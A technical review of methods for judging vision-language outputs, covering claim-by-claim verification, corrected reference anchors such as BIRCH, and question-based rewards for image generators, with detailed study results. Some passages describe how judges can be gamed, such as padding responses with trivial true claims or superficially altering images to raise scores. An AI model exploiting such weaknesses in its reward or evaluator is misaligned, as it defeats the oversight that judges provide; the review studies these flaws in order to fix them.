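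OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 63.7% correctly when the first call included the false sentence, and 84.2% when it didn't. Four other models gained between 3.5 and 8.2 points from leaving it out, but Kimi-K2.5 lost 5.2 points. These models were not acting as judges, and the pictures were deliberately misleading. Still, a false claim in a response could affect a judge's observations in the same way, and the judge would then check the claim against a description influenced by it. Writing the observations in a separate call that leaves out the responses would prevent this, but those observations may not mention the detail in dispute.

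### Checking the premises of each reasoning step

Many responses mix visual facts with reasoning. In a geometry solution, for example, one step may state a length shown in the diagram and the next may use it in a calculation. Some judges, called process reward models, score each step separately, and developers use them to choose the best of several solutions. A low score can mean either that the reasoning is wrong or that the judge misread the diagram.

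*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) develops explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), which tries to separate the two. The model that writes the solution has to state the visual fact behind each step, such as "the radius is 2", or say that the step needs none. A second model reads the image and the question, but not the solution, and extracts a list of facts in a fixed format. The list covers numbers, relations such as "parallel", and how the parts of a figure fit together. A program then gives each stated premise a support score p between 0 and 1. For example, a number counts as supported if it is within 15% of the extracted value, and p is then the extractor's confidence in that value. A clear premise with no match gets 0, and one that the program can't interpret gets 0.5.

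For a solution with M premises, the support scores produce one reliability score r and a discount:

r = exp[(1/M) × Σ log(p + 0.000001)]

discount = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

The judge scores each step from −1 to 1. The program then multiplies the scores of steps that rely on the image by the discount and leaves the other scores unchanged. If a solution has four premises, each with a support score of 0.9, r is 0.9 and the discount is 0.98, so the scores hardly change. If one premise's support score drops to 0, r falls to 0.03 and the discount to 0.01, which moves the score of every step that relies on the image close to zero.

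Zero is the neutral score, so the discount also weakens criticism. If the judge correctly gave a step −0.8 for relying on an invented length, the discount would raise that score towards zero, and the solution could rank higher.

Wang and colleagues added EVPV to six general-purpose models and had them label steps as correct or incorrect. All six improved overall on macro-F1, which gives the two kinds of step equal weight. The gains ranged from 0.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B, which rose from 58.5 to 65.5. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-30B each did worse on two of the five subsets.

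These gains probably came from the list of extracted facts that the judges received in their prompt. The discount probably didn't contribute, because the six judges scored each step either 1 or −1, and multiplying a score by a positive number cannot change its sign.

Further tests with a judge that Wang and colleagues trained themselves support this reading. It scored 67.5 with the extracted facts, 62.1 without them and 59.8 when the researchers shuffled them, so false information about the image was worse than none, as in the experiment with shuffled images. When they removed the image but kept the facts, the score fell to 54.9, so the facts couldn't replace the image. In another test, every judge's performance fell steadily as the researchers randomly altered more of the facts.

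This is the clearest evidence that a claim-checking judge responds to visual information, but the information the researchers manipulated was text. The judge may pay no more attention to the image than before and just have a more useful description to read. That may be enough for someone who only needs correct verdicts, provided the description is accurate.

### From claims to a score

After the verifier checks the claims, a rule turns the results into a verdict, and the choice of rule greatly affects length bias. In the following invented example, one response makes four claims, all true. A second makes nine, two of them false. A third is the second padded with nine more claims that are true but obvious.

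| Rule | 4 claims, none false | 9 claims, 2 false | 18 claims, 2 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false claims (lower is better) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of false claims (lower is better) | 0% | 22% | 11% |
| Number of true claims (higher is better) | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| True claims minus false claims (higher is better) | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Counting false claims favours short responses. If two writers are equally careful, the one who writes more will usually make more mistakes, and a response with no checkable claims gets a perfect score.

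The share of false claims doesn't penalize length in this way, but a response can improve its score by padding. The third response makes the same two errors as the second and gets half the penalty. The two rules can also rank responses differently. If one of the four claims in the first response were false, its share would be 25%, and the nine-claim response would rank higher with 22% even though it contains more errors.

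Crediting true claims favours long responses and recreates informativeness bias, because a response can make up for its false details by adding true ones. Subtracting the false claims doesn't solve this in the example, where the nine-claim response still wins by 5 to 4. The four-claim response wins only if the penalty for each false claim is more than 1.5 points. No penalty is neutral, because the choice depends on how harmful it is to state something false compared with leaving out something true.

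Mistakes by the verifier add to the problem. Suppose that it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false alarm in a completely true response is then:

4 claims: 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

10 claims: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If the scoring rule counts rejected claims and both responses are completely true, the four-claim response would win 34% of the time and the ten-claim response 12%. The rest would be ties, which produce no preference pair, so about three-quarters of the resulting pairs would favour the shorter response although it is no more accurate. Using the share of rejected claims reduces the imbalance to 33% against 18% but doesn't remove it, because the shorter response is still more likely to have no false alarms.

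Yu and colleagues compared the first two rules on real responses. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs when the method counted rejected claims and 83.3% when it used the share of claims rejected. Counting may have done well because all the candidates came from the same model and prompt, which should keep most of them similar in length. The researchers still saw a risk of length bias, so they discarded pairs in which the preferred response was too short until the average difference in length was less than one word. This balances length across the dataset but doesn't make the judge less biased, and individual pairs can still differ in length.

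EVPV's formula can also penalize an invented fact less in a longer solution. One unsupported premise among four reduces the discount to 0.01, but one among 20 reduces it only to 0.39 if the other 19 have support scores of 0.9.

Some methods let the judge decide the overall score. In *VisExMEM* (2026), a metric for image captions, the judge is prompted to locate the visual evidence for each claim, score how well it supports the claim, and base an overall score on the results without a fixed formula. A serious error can then count for more than a trivial one, but fluency and length can also influence the score again, as they can in the last two stages of Kumar and colleagues' chain.

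Any rule that counts claims also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several splitters for text. An older prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, while their own trained model produced 8.1. One mistake about "the two children in red coats" could therefore count as one false claim or as several. Magomere and colleagues treat a passage as supported only if every claim in it is supported, so each extra claim gives the passage another chance to fail.

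### What splitting leaves out

Claim checking finds false statements but not omissions. If a user asks how many exits a floor plan shows, the response "This is a floor plan of an office" contains no false claims but doesn't answer the question. Kumar and colleagues partly address this in their fourth stage, where completeness is one of the criteria for reasoning tasks. A method that only counts errors needs a separate check that the response answers the question.

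In EVPV, the model under evaluation can also leave premises out. If it declares no visual premise for a step that needs the image, the discount does not apply to that step. Wang and colleagues had 1,780 solution steps checked and found that 1,305 needed the image. The models had declared no visual premise for 77 of these (5.9%). The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and 1.2% for the largest, with 38 billion.

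Models split responses into claims fairly accurately, at least for text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misrepresented the response, while 13 (3.2%) were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. The model missed three claims.

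Context can matter even when each claim makes sense by itself. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested this by having a model decide whether an image supports a short statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Judging each claim separately and combining the verdicts by rule was less accurate than judging the whole statement. Splitting helped slightly when the model saw the claims together as parts of one statement. The best accuracy was 75.4% for whole statements, 75.7% for claims shown together and 76.5% when the model did the splitting itself. Almost two-thirds of the statements contained only one claim, so splitting might help more with long responses.

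However, the methods made different mistakes. Judging whole statements and judging their claims together gave different results for 2,367 of the 17,901 test items. Vethiappan and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the right label from the pattern of answers, which raised accuracy to 80.3%. This suggests using claim checking alongside an overall judgment rather than in place of it.

Some splitters remove context on purpose. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method that provides factuality guarantees for answers about images, prompts the splitter to restate hedged claims as plain assertions, so "The sign possibly reads 'Bakery'" would become "The sign reads 'Bakery'". This makes the claim easier to check, but a judge using the same prompt would penalize a cautious mistake as heavily as a confident one. The prompt also excludes interpretive claims, such as that a scene is serene, so a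 response could contain any number of them without being penalized.

Research on text fact-checking also gives reason for caution about splitting responses into claims. *MiniCheck*, a 2024 paper on checking text against documents, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed results for specialized models. It advised against splitting until the benefit was clear, because splitting raised costs two- to fourfold. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a possible explanation. On one dataset, splitting improved F1 by 0.06 when each claim came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when every claim came with the same evidence. An image judge usually gets the same image for every claim, so it has to find the relevant part itself.

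### Errors by the verifier

Claim checking can help when a judge can read the relevant fact from the image but doesn't use it, as happened in more than half of the errors in the test with counterfactual pairs. But splitting a response into claims doesn't make the verifier better at reading the image. If the verifier misreads the image, it will probably get the yes-or-no question wrong too, and the list of checks will make its verdict look more trustworthy than it is.

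Even good verifiers make many mistakes on difficult material. The best one that Wan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score of only about 73% when deciding whether a segment of video or audio supported a claim. EVPV's fact extractor found 92% of the facts needed to solve a problem, but human annotators judged that the image didn't support 18% of the facts it listed. That figure was 26% for relations between parts of a figure. A correct premise can therefore look unsupported because the extractor misread the diagram.

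The risk is greatest when the same model writes the response and verifies it, since it may misread the image in the same way both times. In one of Yu and colleagues' set-ups, OmniLMM 12B labels its own responses. Using a different model as the verifier would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

### The number of model calls

An ordinary pairwise judge needs one call per pair, or two if it sees the responses in both orders. With Yu and colleagues' method, comparing the four-claim and nine-claim responses from the example would mean splitting both into claims, rewriting the claims as questions and running the verifier on all 13 questions. Each verifier call takes little compute because the answer is only one word, but the total is considerable. On a machine with eight A100 processors, collecting data for their 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours and training it took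 six.

Kumar and colleagues' chain needs only one call, but its output is much longer. EVPV reads the image once per problem and then uses one judge call per step, which comes to 81 calls for eight solutions with ten steps each. Wang and colleagues compare this with TIM-PRM, a judge that uses a tool to look up visual evidence in about 21% of steps. For the same solutions, TIM-PRM would need 80 judge calls and about 17 tool calls, compared with EVPV's 80 judge calls and one image reading.

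## Does it help to correct the answers first and compare them with the correction?

Claim checking produces a list of small verdicts that a rule must then combine. Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and CoRrectness with a Truthful AnCHor), which keeps the answers whole instead. The judge corrects both candidate answers against the image, merges the corrections into one text and compares the original answers with that text. BIRCH raised agreement for all eight judges in the study, but most of the informativeness bias remained.

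### Building the reference

BIRCH needs no training, only two calls to the same model. In the first call, the judge receives the image, the question, both answers and a warning that the answers may be wrong. It revises each answer separately. It must correct anything that conflicts with the image and remove anything the image cannot support, explaining what it removed and why, and change nothing else. It then merges the two revised answers into one text, the "anchor". If both answers make the same point, it keeps the more accurate and detailed version.

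In one of the paper's examples, an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747, although the picture doesn't confirm the model. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed. It checks the other answer in the same way and combines the two into the anchor, which should therefore cover every detail from either answer, corrected where necessary.

In the second call, the judge receives the image, the question, the two original answers and the anchor. The name "Boeing 747" now conflicts with the anchor, so the judge can catch the error by comparing two texts instead of checking the image while it weighs the answers. The prompt still lists depth and level of detail among the criteria. The aim is for the judge to keep rewarding detail, but only if it is true.

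### A caption or the judge's own answer as the reference

Writing the reference without looking at the candidate answers would be simpler, and Zou and colleagues tested two ways to do this. One is to have the judge write a caption for the image first. In the park bench example, the caption doesn't mention whether a name is visible, so the judge still accepts an invented name. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, a caption never raised or lowered agreement by more than 1.8 percentage points.

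The other option is to use the judge's own answer to the question. This works for the park bench example, because the judge writes that no sign gives the park's name and then rejects the answer that names the park. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark.

| GPT-4o | No reference | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 66.5% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Agreement, more informative answer better | 85.3% | 80.7% | 90.1% |
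| Agreement, less informative answer better | 26.3% | 31.8% | 45.3% |
| Informativeness bias | 59.0 points | 48.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Length bias | 32.9 points | 16.9 points | 20.3 points |

When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its informativeness bias fell by 10.1 points. Just over half of that drop came from better verdicts where the less informative answer was right, but the other 4.6 points came from worse verdicts where the more informative answer was right.

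The reason is that the judge penalizes true details that its own answer lacks. In one case, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to name the make of a car and answered Volkswagen, as the logo showed. Both candidates also got the make right, but one added that the car was probably electric or hybrid, citing its charging cable. Human annotators preferred that answer, while the judge dismissed the addition as speculation. When given BIRCH's anchor, which mentioned the cable, the judge chose the more detailed answer. The judge had been prompted to keep its own answer concise, so a longer reference might have done less harm.

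The drop in GPT-4o's overall agreement also depends on the benchmark's uneven mix of pairs. With an even split, using its own answer would raise agreement from 55.8% to 56.3%, and BIRCH would raise it to 67.7%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with text-only judges using *RevisEval*, a forerunner of BIRCH. A model revises one of the two answers, picked at random, with the other as a guide, and the judge uses the revision as its reference. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests, using GPT-4's own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with people from 70.9% to 67.7%, while using a revised answer raised it to 72.9%. On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow their instructions precisely, GPT-4's own answer raised agreement from 72.6% to 79.9%, slightly more than the revised answer did (79.0%). The researchers think this is probably because LLMBar's instructions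 have a single best response. The judge's own answer is therefore a reasonable reference for questions with one right answer, but a poor one when several answers would be good.

Cai and colleagues told ten newer judges to answer the question themselves before judging an answer that came with a persuasive explanation. On average, the judges then rejected 27.5% of the wrong answers, up from 24.4%, but they also rejected 13.3% of the correct ones, up from 11.3%. Without the persuasive explanation, they rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers. When calculated from the averages for persuasive explanations, the signal detection measure of how well the judges distinguished right from wrong answers is about 0.5 with or without the instruction, which suggests that the instruction mainly made them stricter. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. It rejected 37.4% of the wrong answers, up from 30.8%, with almost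 no increase in false rejections.

### How much bias remains

BIRCH improved GPT-4o's verdicts on both kinds of pair, by 4.8 points where the more informative answer was better and by 19 points where it was worse. Informativeness bias fell by the difference, 14.2 points. The gain in agreement is therefore partly a general improvement and partly a reduction in bias. The table shows the bias before and after BIRCH for the four other judges for which Zou and colleagues report both figures, again on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark.

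| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement, less informative answer better | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 52.9 → 35.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% | 40.6 → 31.4 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% → 71.2% | 33.3% → 46.2% | 47.1 → 36.7 points |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 39.1% → 44.4% | 29.5 → 27.5 points |

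Llama's bias fell the most, by 17 points, but about two-thirds of it remained. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's bias remained. Even with BIRCH, all five judges performed close to random guessing when the less informative answer was correct, with agreement between 44% and 52%.

The anchor itself may sustain some of the bias, because it combines the details of both answers and can make a short, correct answer look incomplete. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different task, in which GPT-4o had to detect unsafe replies. With a reference answer, GPT-4o caught 70% of the unsafe replies instead of 34%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 45% to 30%. It began to flag safe but curt replies, such as a plain "no", because they differed from the more detailed reference. In one of BIRCH's published successes,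 the judge likewise preferred an answer partly because it was closer to the anchor's "depth and detail". That answer was the right one, but the same reasoning would favour a detailed answer with an error in it.

Zou and colleagues describe BIRCH as a way to return the judge's attention to the image. With BIRCH, the judge gives better verdicts on the pairs where detail misleads it, which is indirect evidence for this. Measuring the image reliance score with BIRCH would test this directly, but they don't report that score.

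### Why weaker models gain less

With BIRCH, agreement rose by between 2.6 and 9.8 points across the eight judges and two benchmarks. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B gained the most, with more than nine points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and between five and six on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge without BIRCH, gained 5.7 points there and 3.9 on VL-RewardBench. The older models LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-1.6-34B gained only about three points on each benchmark.

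A judge can correct an answer only if it can detect its errors. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the original answers and the anchors for correctness. The original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's anchors averaged 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 4.4. These scores fit the explanation, although GPT-5 is itself a multimodal judge and may have scored the anchors higher because they were fuller.

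Weaker vision seems a more likely cause of Phi-4-multimodal's small gain than the researchers' explanation, which is that its bias was low to begin with, so there was less to correct. Their explanation is doubtful because, on the pairs where the less informative answer was better, Phi-4 had as much room to improve as Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained only 5.3 points to Gemini's 12.7.

### The cost of the extra call

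On a single A100 processor, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B took 3.87 seconds per pair without BIRCH and 7.47 seconds with it. The times for GPT-4o or Gemini could be quite different, but each would also need one extra call. The number of calls doesn't grow with the length of the answers, as it does in claim-by-claim checking with a separate verifier. Longer answers still lead to more output, since the judge writes out both revised answers and then the merged version.

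Some of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than the correction. But the caption and the judge's own answer also take an extra call, and neither helped much. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly with text. Taking a majority vote over three GPT-4 runs without a reference raised agreement on LLMBar from 72.6% to 74.9%, while one revision followed by one judgment reached 79.0%. The revision's advantage over voting was smaller on AlpacaFarm, at about one point, and on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, at about two.

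Revision also reduced position bias in some of these tests. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 17.9% of LLMBar pairs without revision and 7.9% with it. On MT-Bench, the rate fell from 10.3% to 5.9%, while on AlpacaFarm it stayed at about 20%. Zou and colleagues don't report position bias for BIRCH.

### When the judge's correction is wrong

The biggest weakness of BIRCH is that the judge writes its own reference, the anchor. In one example, the question is how many likes a TikTok user had, and the chart shows 5,200 million. The shorter answer gives this figure, while the longer one gives 5.2 million. GPT-4o put 5.2 million in the anchor, then chose the longer answer because it matched. The second call couldn't catch the mistake because its prompt presented the anchor as reliable.

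The judge may have misread the chart or copied the figure from the longer answer, which it could see while writing the anchor. The judge could also copy from the answers in Kumar and colleagues' chain, but BIRCH cannot avoid this risk by hiding the answers, because the judge has to see them to correct them.

Judges probably miss errors often. *Seeing Isn't Believing* tested four vision-language judges on more than 4,000 outputs with deliberately introduced faults. The judges often missed the faults, in some cases more than half of them, and had particular trouble with spatial relations. If a judge misses an error while correcting an answer, the error stays in the corrected version used as the anchor, and the comparison then treats it as correct.

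*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usefulness of a self-written reference depends on the judge's ability. In the study, 11 text models answered questions themselves, then used their answers as the reference for judging other answers. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. A judge with a wrong reference can reject a correct answer because it doesn't match. The threshold will differ between tasks, and a BIRCH anchor has the advantage of starting from two existing answers, but a wrong anchor can also lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

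A good anchor doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. In one example, the question was what fills a balloon in a picture. One answer said a light gas, while the other described the balloon's shape, surface and string at length without saying what was inside. GPT-4o's anchor correctly said that the balloon contained gas, probably helium, but the judge chose the second answer for its detail. Nothing in that answer was false, so comparing it with the anchor could reveal only the omission, which the judge overlooked.

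### The corrected labels

BIRCH's results use the same hand-corrected labels as the bias measurements. Zou and colleagues don't report how many labels they changed or how BIRCH performs on the original ones. They scored every method against the same corrected labels, and GPT-4o's gain of 9.3 points is about 720 of the 7,756 pairs in the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, so a few dozen corrections could not explain it. But the researchers who designed BIRCH also decided which labels were wrong. If they tended to prefer the more cautious answer, as they did for the picture of the flags, their corrections would favour a method that removes unsupported claims. Publishing the results on the original labels would show how much difference this makes.

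## What changes when the output being judged is an image?

To evaluate a text response about a picture, the judge splits the response into claims and checks them against the picture. For a generated image, it splits the prompt into requirements and asks whether the image meets each one. All images generated from the same prompt therefore face the same questions, which removes a source of bias in judging text, where a response can gain or lose points by making more claims.

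Questions based on the prompt catch omissions, which claim checking misses, but they don't catch faults that the prompt never mentions, such as a hand with six fingers.

### From a prompt to a list of questions

The method comes from question-based metrics for image generators. A language model turns the prompt into questions, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that fit the prompt. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that questions in earlier metrics often covered two facts at once or repeated one another.

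In DSG, a language model breaks the prompt into its smallest units of meaning. A unit can be an object, a property of an object, a relation between two objects, or a feature of the whole picture, such as its lighting. The model then writes a yes-or-no question for each unit and records which questions depend on others. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% covered a single fact and 97.5% were unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% for TIFA, an earlier metric. Duplicate questions distort the score because they count the same requirement twice.

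The dependencies matter because "Is the motorcycle blue?" makes sense only if there is a motorcycle. Vision-language models often answer that an image contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. So when the answer to a question is no, DSG skips the questions that depend on it.

The prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint-chipped doors" yields five questions: is there a motorcycle, is it blue, are there doors, is their paint chipped, and is the motorcycle parked by them? If an image shows only the paint-chipped doors, a model that wrongly answers yes to the colour and position questions would give it four out of five, or 80%. If DSG skips those two questions, the score is 40% when they count as failures and 67% when they are left out of the average. Counting them as failures lowers the score more for a missing object than for a wrong colour, which seems right.

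Even when the questions are good, the model answering them can get them wrong. PaLI, the best of the three answering models that Cho and colleagues tested, gave the same answer as people to 73.8% of the questions. It did well on whether objects were present but very badly on written text, where it said yes to almost any image that contained some text. This inflates the score, because the expected answer is normally yes. PaLI's answers gave images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 an average score of 80.5%, compared with 59.1% from human answers to the same questions. Newer models read text far better, but any judge that tends to say yes will inflate scores in the same way.

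### AlphaGRPO's reward

*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions as a reward for training Bagel, a model that both interprets and generates images. In a pilot test, the judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, scored two images generated for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". It gave both an overall score of 0.848, although only one matched the prompt. When asked whether the tree partially hides the bench, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.592 for the wrong image and 0.914 for the right one.

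This is a single example, but it suggests the probability is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so a judge that gave only yes-or-no answers would probably have passed both images.

In the full method, a language model first writes two sets of questions. Semantic questions test whether the image matches the prompt, in ten categories such as count, colour and position. Quality questions test whether the image is well made, in eight categories such as anatomy, lighting and physical plausibility, and cover some faults that questions about the prompt miss. The model has to turn abstract descriptions into visible evidence, so for hot coffee it writes a question about steam rising from the cup. A filter then checks that the questions are suitable for evaluating an image, and the researchers drop any prompt that produces more than 50 questions.

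The judge answers each question separately. Its score for a question is the probability of "yes" relative to the two possible answers, and the reward combines the averages of the two sets:

question score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

reward = √(average semantic score × average quality score)

Averaging the semantic and quality questions separately gives the two sets equal weight. The prompt "A blue ship moves through the sky" produces three semantic and five quality questions, so a single average would give quality more weight than the content of the prompt.

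Huang and colleagues also tested whether the questions need to be so narrow by merging each prompt's questions into at most ten broader ones and training Bagel again. Bagel's counting score on GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, was 74.0 before any training, 82.5 after training with the full set of questions, and 71.8 after training with the merged set. On a second benchmark, TIIF-Bench, merging made little difference. Narrow questions therefore seem to matter most for counts and positions, where a broad question can miss one wrong detail.

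The evidence that the reward matches people's preferences is weaker. For 200 prompts, annotators compared images from Bagel before and after training. They preferred the trained model's image in 40.5% of cases and the original's in 30.5%, with ties in the rest. The reward was higher for the trained model's image in 51.3% of cases and for the original's in 34.7%. The trained model came out ahead on both measures, but these totals don't show whether the annotators preferred the same images that received the higher reward.

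### One failed check under three rules

*LatentUM* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the checks more strictly. The model judges its own images with multiple-choice questions. For the prompt "five black teddy bears", it asks how many bears there are, with options from 0 to 10, which of ten colours they are, and whether a bear is present. Each check's score is the probability of the correct option relative to all the options, and the reward is the product of these scores. The first two questions don't have yes-or-no answers, so a habit of saying yes doesn't help with them.

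The following invented example compares the rules on the prompt "two red cups on a wooden table". The four checks are whether the image shows cups, whether there are exactly two, whether they are red and whether they stand on a wooden table.

| Image | Scores on the four checks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
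| Fails one | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Fails two | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Judge is unsure about all four | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The arithmetic mean lets three good results make up for a clear failure, so the image with one failure ranks above the one the judge is unsure about. The other two rules reverse that order. One failure also lowers the arithmetic mean less when a longer prompt leads to more checks. With 20 checks, it would fall only from 0.95 to 0.91.

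The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, so the two rules always rank images of the same prompt in the same order. The gaps between the scores differ, which matters in GRPO because the size of the reward determines how strongly training favours an image. Compared with an image that meets all four checks, an image that fails one scores almost as badly under the product as an image that fails two, so a model gains little reward for fixing one of two mistakes. One wrong answer from the judge can also remove nearly all the reward for a correct image.

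The choice of rule also changes benchmark results. GenEval 2, a newer version of GenEval, reports both means. After training with its own reward, Jin and colleagues' model rose from 68.1 to 72.9 on the arithmetic mean and from 21.4 to 31.3 on the geometric mean. The arithmetic means suggest that the model meets most requirements, but the geometric means suggest that it still often misses at least one.

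AlphaGRPO takes the arithmetic mean of the scores within each set of questions, then the geometric mean of the two results. If the image with one failed check has an average quality score of 0.90, its reward is √(0.73 × 0.90), or 0.81. An image that meets all four requirements but has a quality score of 0.65 gets √(0.95 × 0.65), or 0.79. The better-looking image gets the higher reward despite its failed check, much as a detailed answer can win despite a false detail. LatentUM's reward has no separate quality score that could outweigh a failed check.

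LatentUM's questions have a different weakness. An object counts only if it is complete and nothing partly covers it, so an image that correctly shows a tree partially hiding a bench would fail. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the reward only on prompts that specify objects and their properties and relations, and that open-ended prompts would need a broader reward.

### Human ratings of the individual checks

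Few studies ask people to rate the individual checks as well as the final score. *VisExMEM* collects both kinds of rating in AGITA-Bench, a benchmark of 300 photographs with captions and 300 generated images with their prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol split the captions and prompts into 8,735 atomic claims. Annotators rated how well the image supports each claim, from 0 to 4, and how well image and text match overall, from 1 to 5.

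They also rated the splitting, and considered 93.35% of the claims reasonable as written, meaning clear, not redundant and in no need of further splitting or merging. We can infer little from this figure about requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol left out, because the annotators were rating the claims it had produced. Cho and colleagues measured omissions for DSG, and on their 30 prompts the questions covered everything that human annotators had listed.

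Human raters were not noticeably more consistent when they judged single claims instead of the overall match. Seven annotators rated the same 30 pairs, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for the overall match and 0.56 for single claims. Only one person rated each of the other 570 pairs. Even a good judge can therefore be expected to disagree with some of the labels on single claims.

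The trained VisExMEM models use essentially the same yes/no ratio as AlphaGRPO. A separate detector first marks the parts of the image relevant to each claim, and the overall score is the arithmetic mean of the claim scores. The model writes its explanation only afterwards, so a persuasive explanation can't change the score. However, as in the cup example, one serious error in a long caption lowers the mean only slightly.

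The researchers also tested untrained models with two prompts, one for an overall judgment and one for splitting the text, checking the claims and combining the results. The table shows the average over eight benchmarks and the correlation with the overall human ratings in AGITA-Bench.

| Judge | Benchmark average, overall → split | Correlation with human ratings, overall → split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.3 → 60.3 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
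| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0 → 56.1 | 0.45 → 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 → 77.6 | 0.62 → 0.67 |

All three judges improved, but unevenly. About three-quarters of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on the benchmarks came from Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order. Its score there rose from 58.5 to 80.0. Separate checks should help most on this kind of test, because a judge relying on an overall impression can easily mistake who is doing what to whom. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at counting fell slightly. Splitting also raised the cost of all its tests from about $150 to about $650. The gains are in accuracy and correlation, so we can't tell from them whether any particular bias fell.

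### Typical-looking images

A typical-looking image can mislead a judge in the way that well-written text can. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested whether automatic metrics prefer such an image to one that follows the prompt. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

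The researchers tested 900 such pairs, split equally among animals, objects and people. A majority of human annotators chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on the subject. GPT-5 gave the correct image the higher score in only 51% to 56%. CLIPScore, an older metric that compares the whole image with the whole prompt, did so in 25% to 32%.

GPT-5's result is hard to interpret because equal scores counted as failures. Some of its errors may have been ties, and it may simply have failed to detect the branch. CLIPScore's result is clearer. Its scores are fine-grained, so ties should be rare, and a metric that merely failed to detect the branch would score the correct image higher about half the time. Something in the typical images must have raised their scores.

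Splitting the prompt into separate questions might help, because a question about the number of branches doesn't mention the animal. None of the metrics that Roy and colleagues compared splits the prompt, so their results can't confirm that splitting helps.

### Changes that raise the score without improving the match

A judge can also respond to changes that leave an image's content unchanged. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered the look of generated images or added marks that were not evidence of a better match to the prompt. They compared each judge's average score before and after the changes, using 500 images covering people, animals, illustrations, and indoor and outdoor scenes.

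All eight judges gave higher scores to altered images in many of these tests. In the worst case, GPT-4o's average for one kind of scene rose from 1.14 to 2.05, but many other increases were only a few hundredths of a point. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, and GPT-4o mini had the lowest share of tests in which the average rose, at about 65%. Any increase counted, however small, and chance alone would produce one about half the time, so that share is only about 15 percentage points above chance.

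The researchers separately tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 mini, telling it to ignore superficial changes that don't affect the match with the prompt and having it reason step by step. The table gives its average score for the unaltered images and the average increase across seven kinds of change, calculated from the published results. It leaves out the outdoor scenes, where two of the changes didn't apply.

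| Instructions to GPT-4.1 mini | Score for unaltered images | Average increase after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 5.2% |
| Told to disregard superficial changes | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| Reason step by step | 1.72 | 5.3% |

The warning made the judge slightly stricter with every image, but the altered images kept their advantage. Similarly, when Cai and colleagues told judges to answer a question themselves first, the judges rejected more answers, both right and wrong. An instruction can change how strict a judge is without helping it tell which features to ignore.

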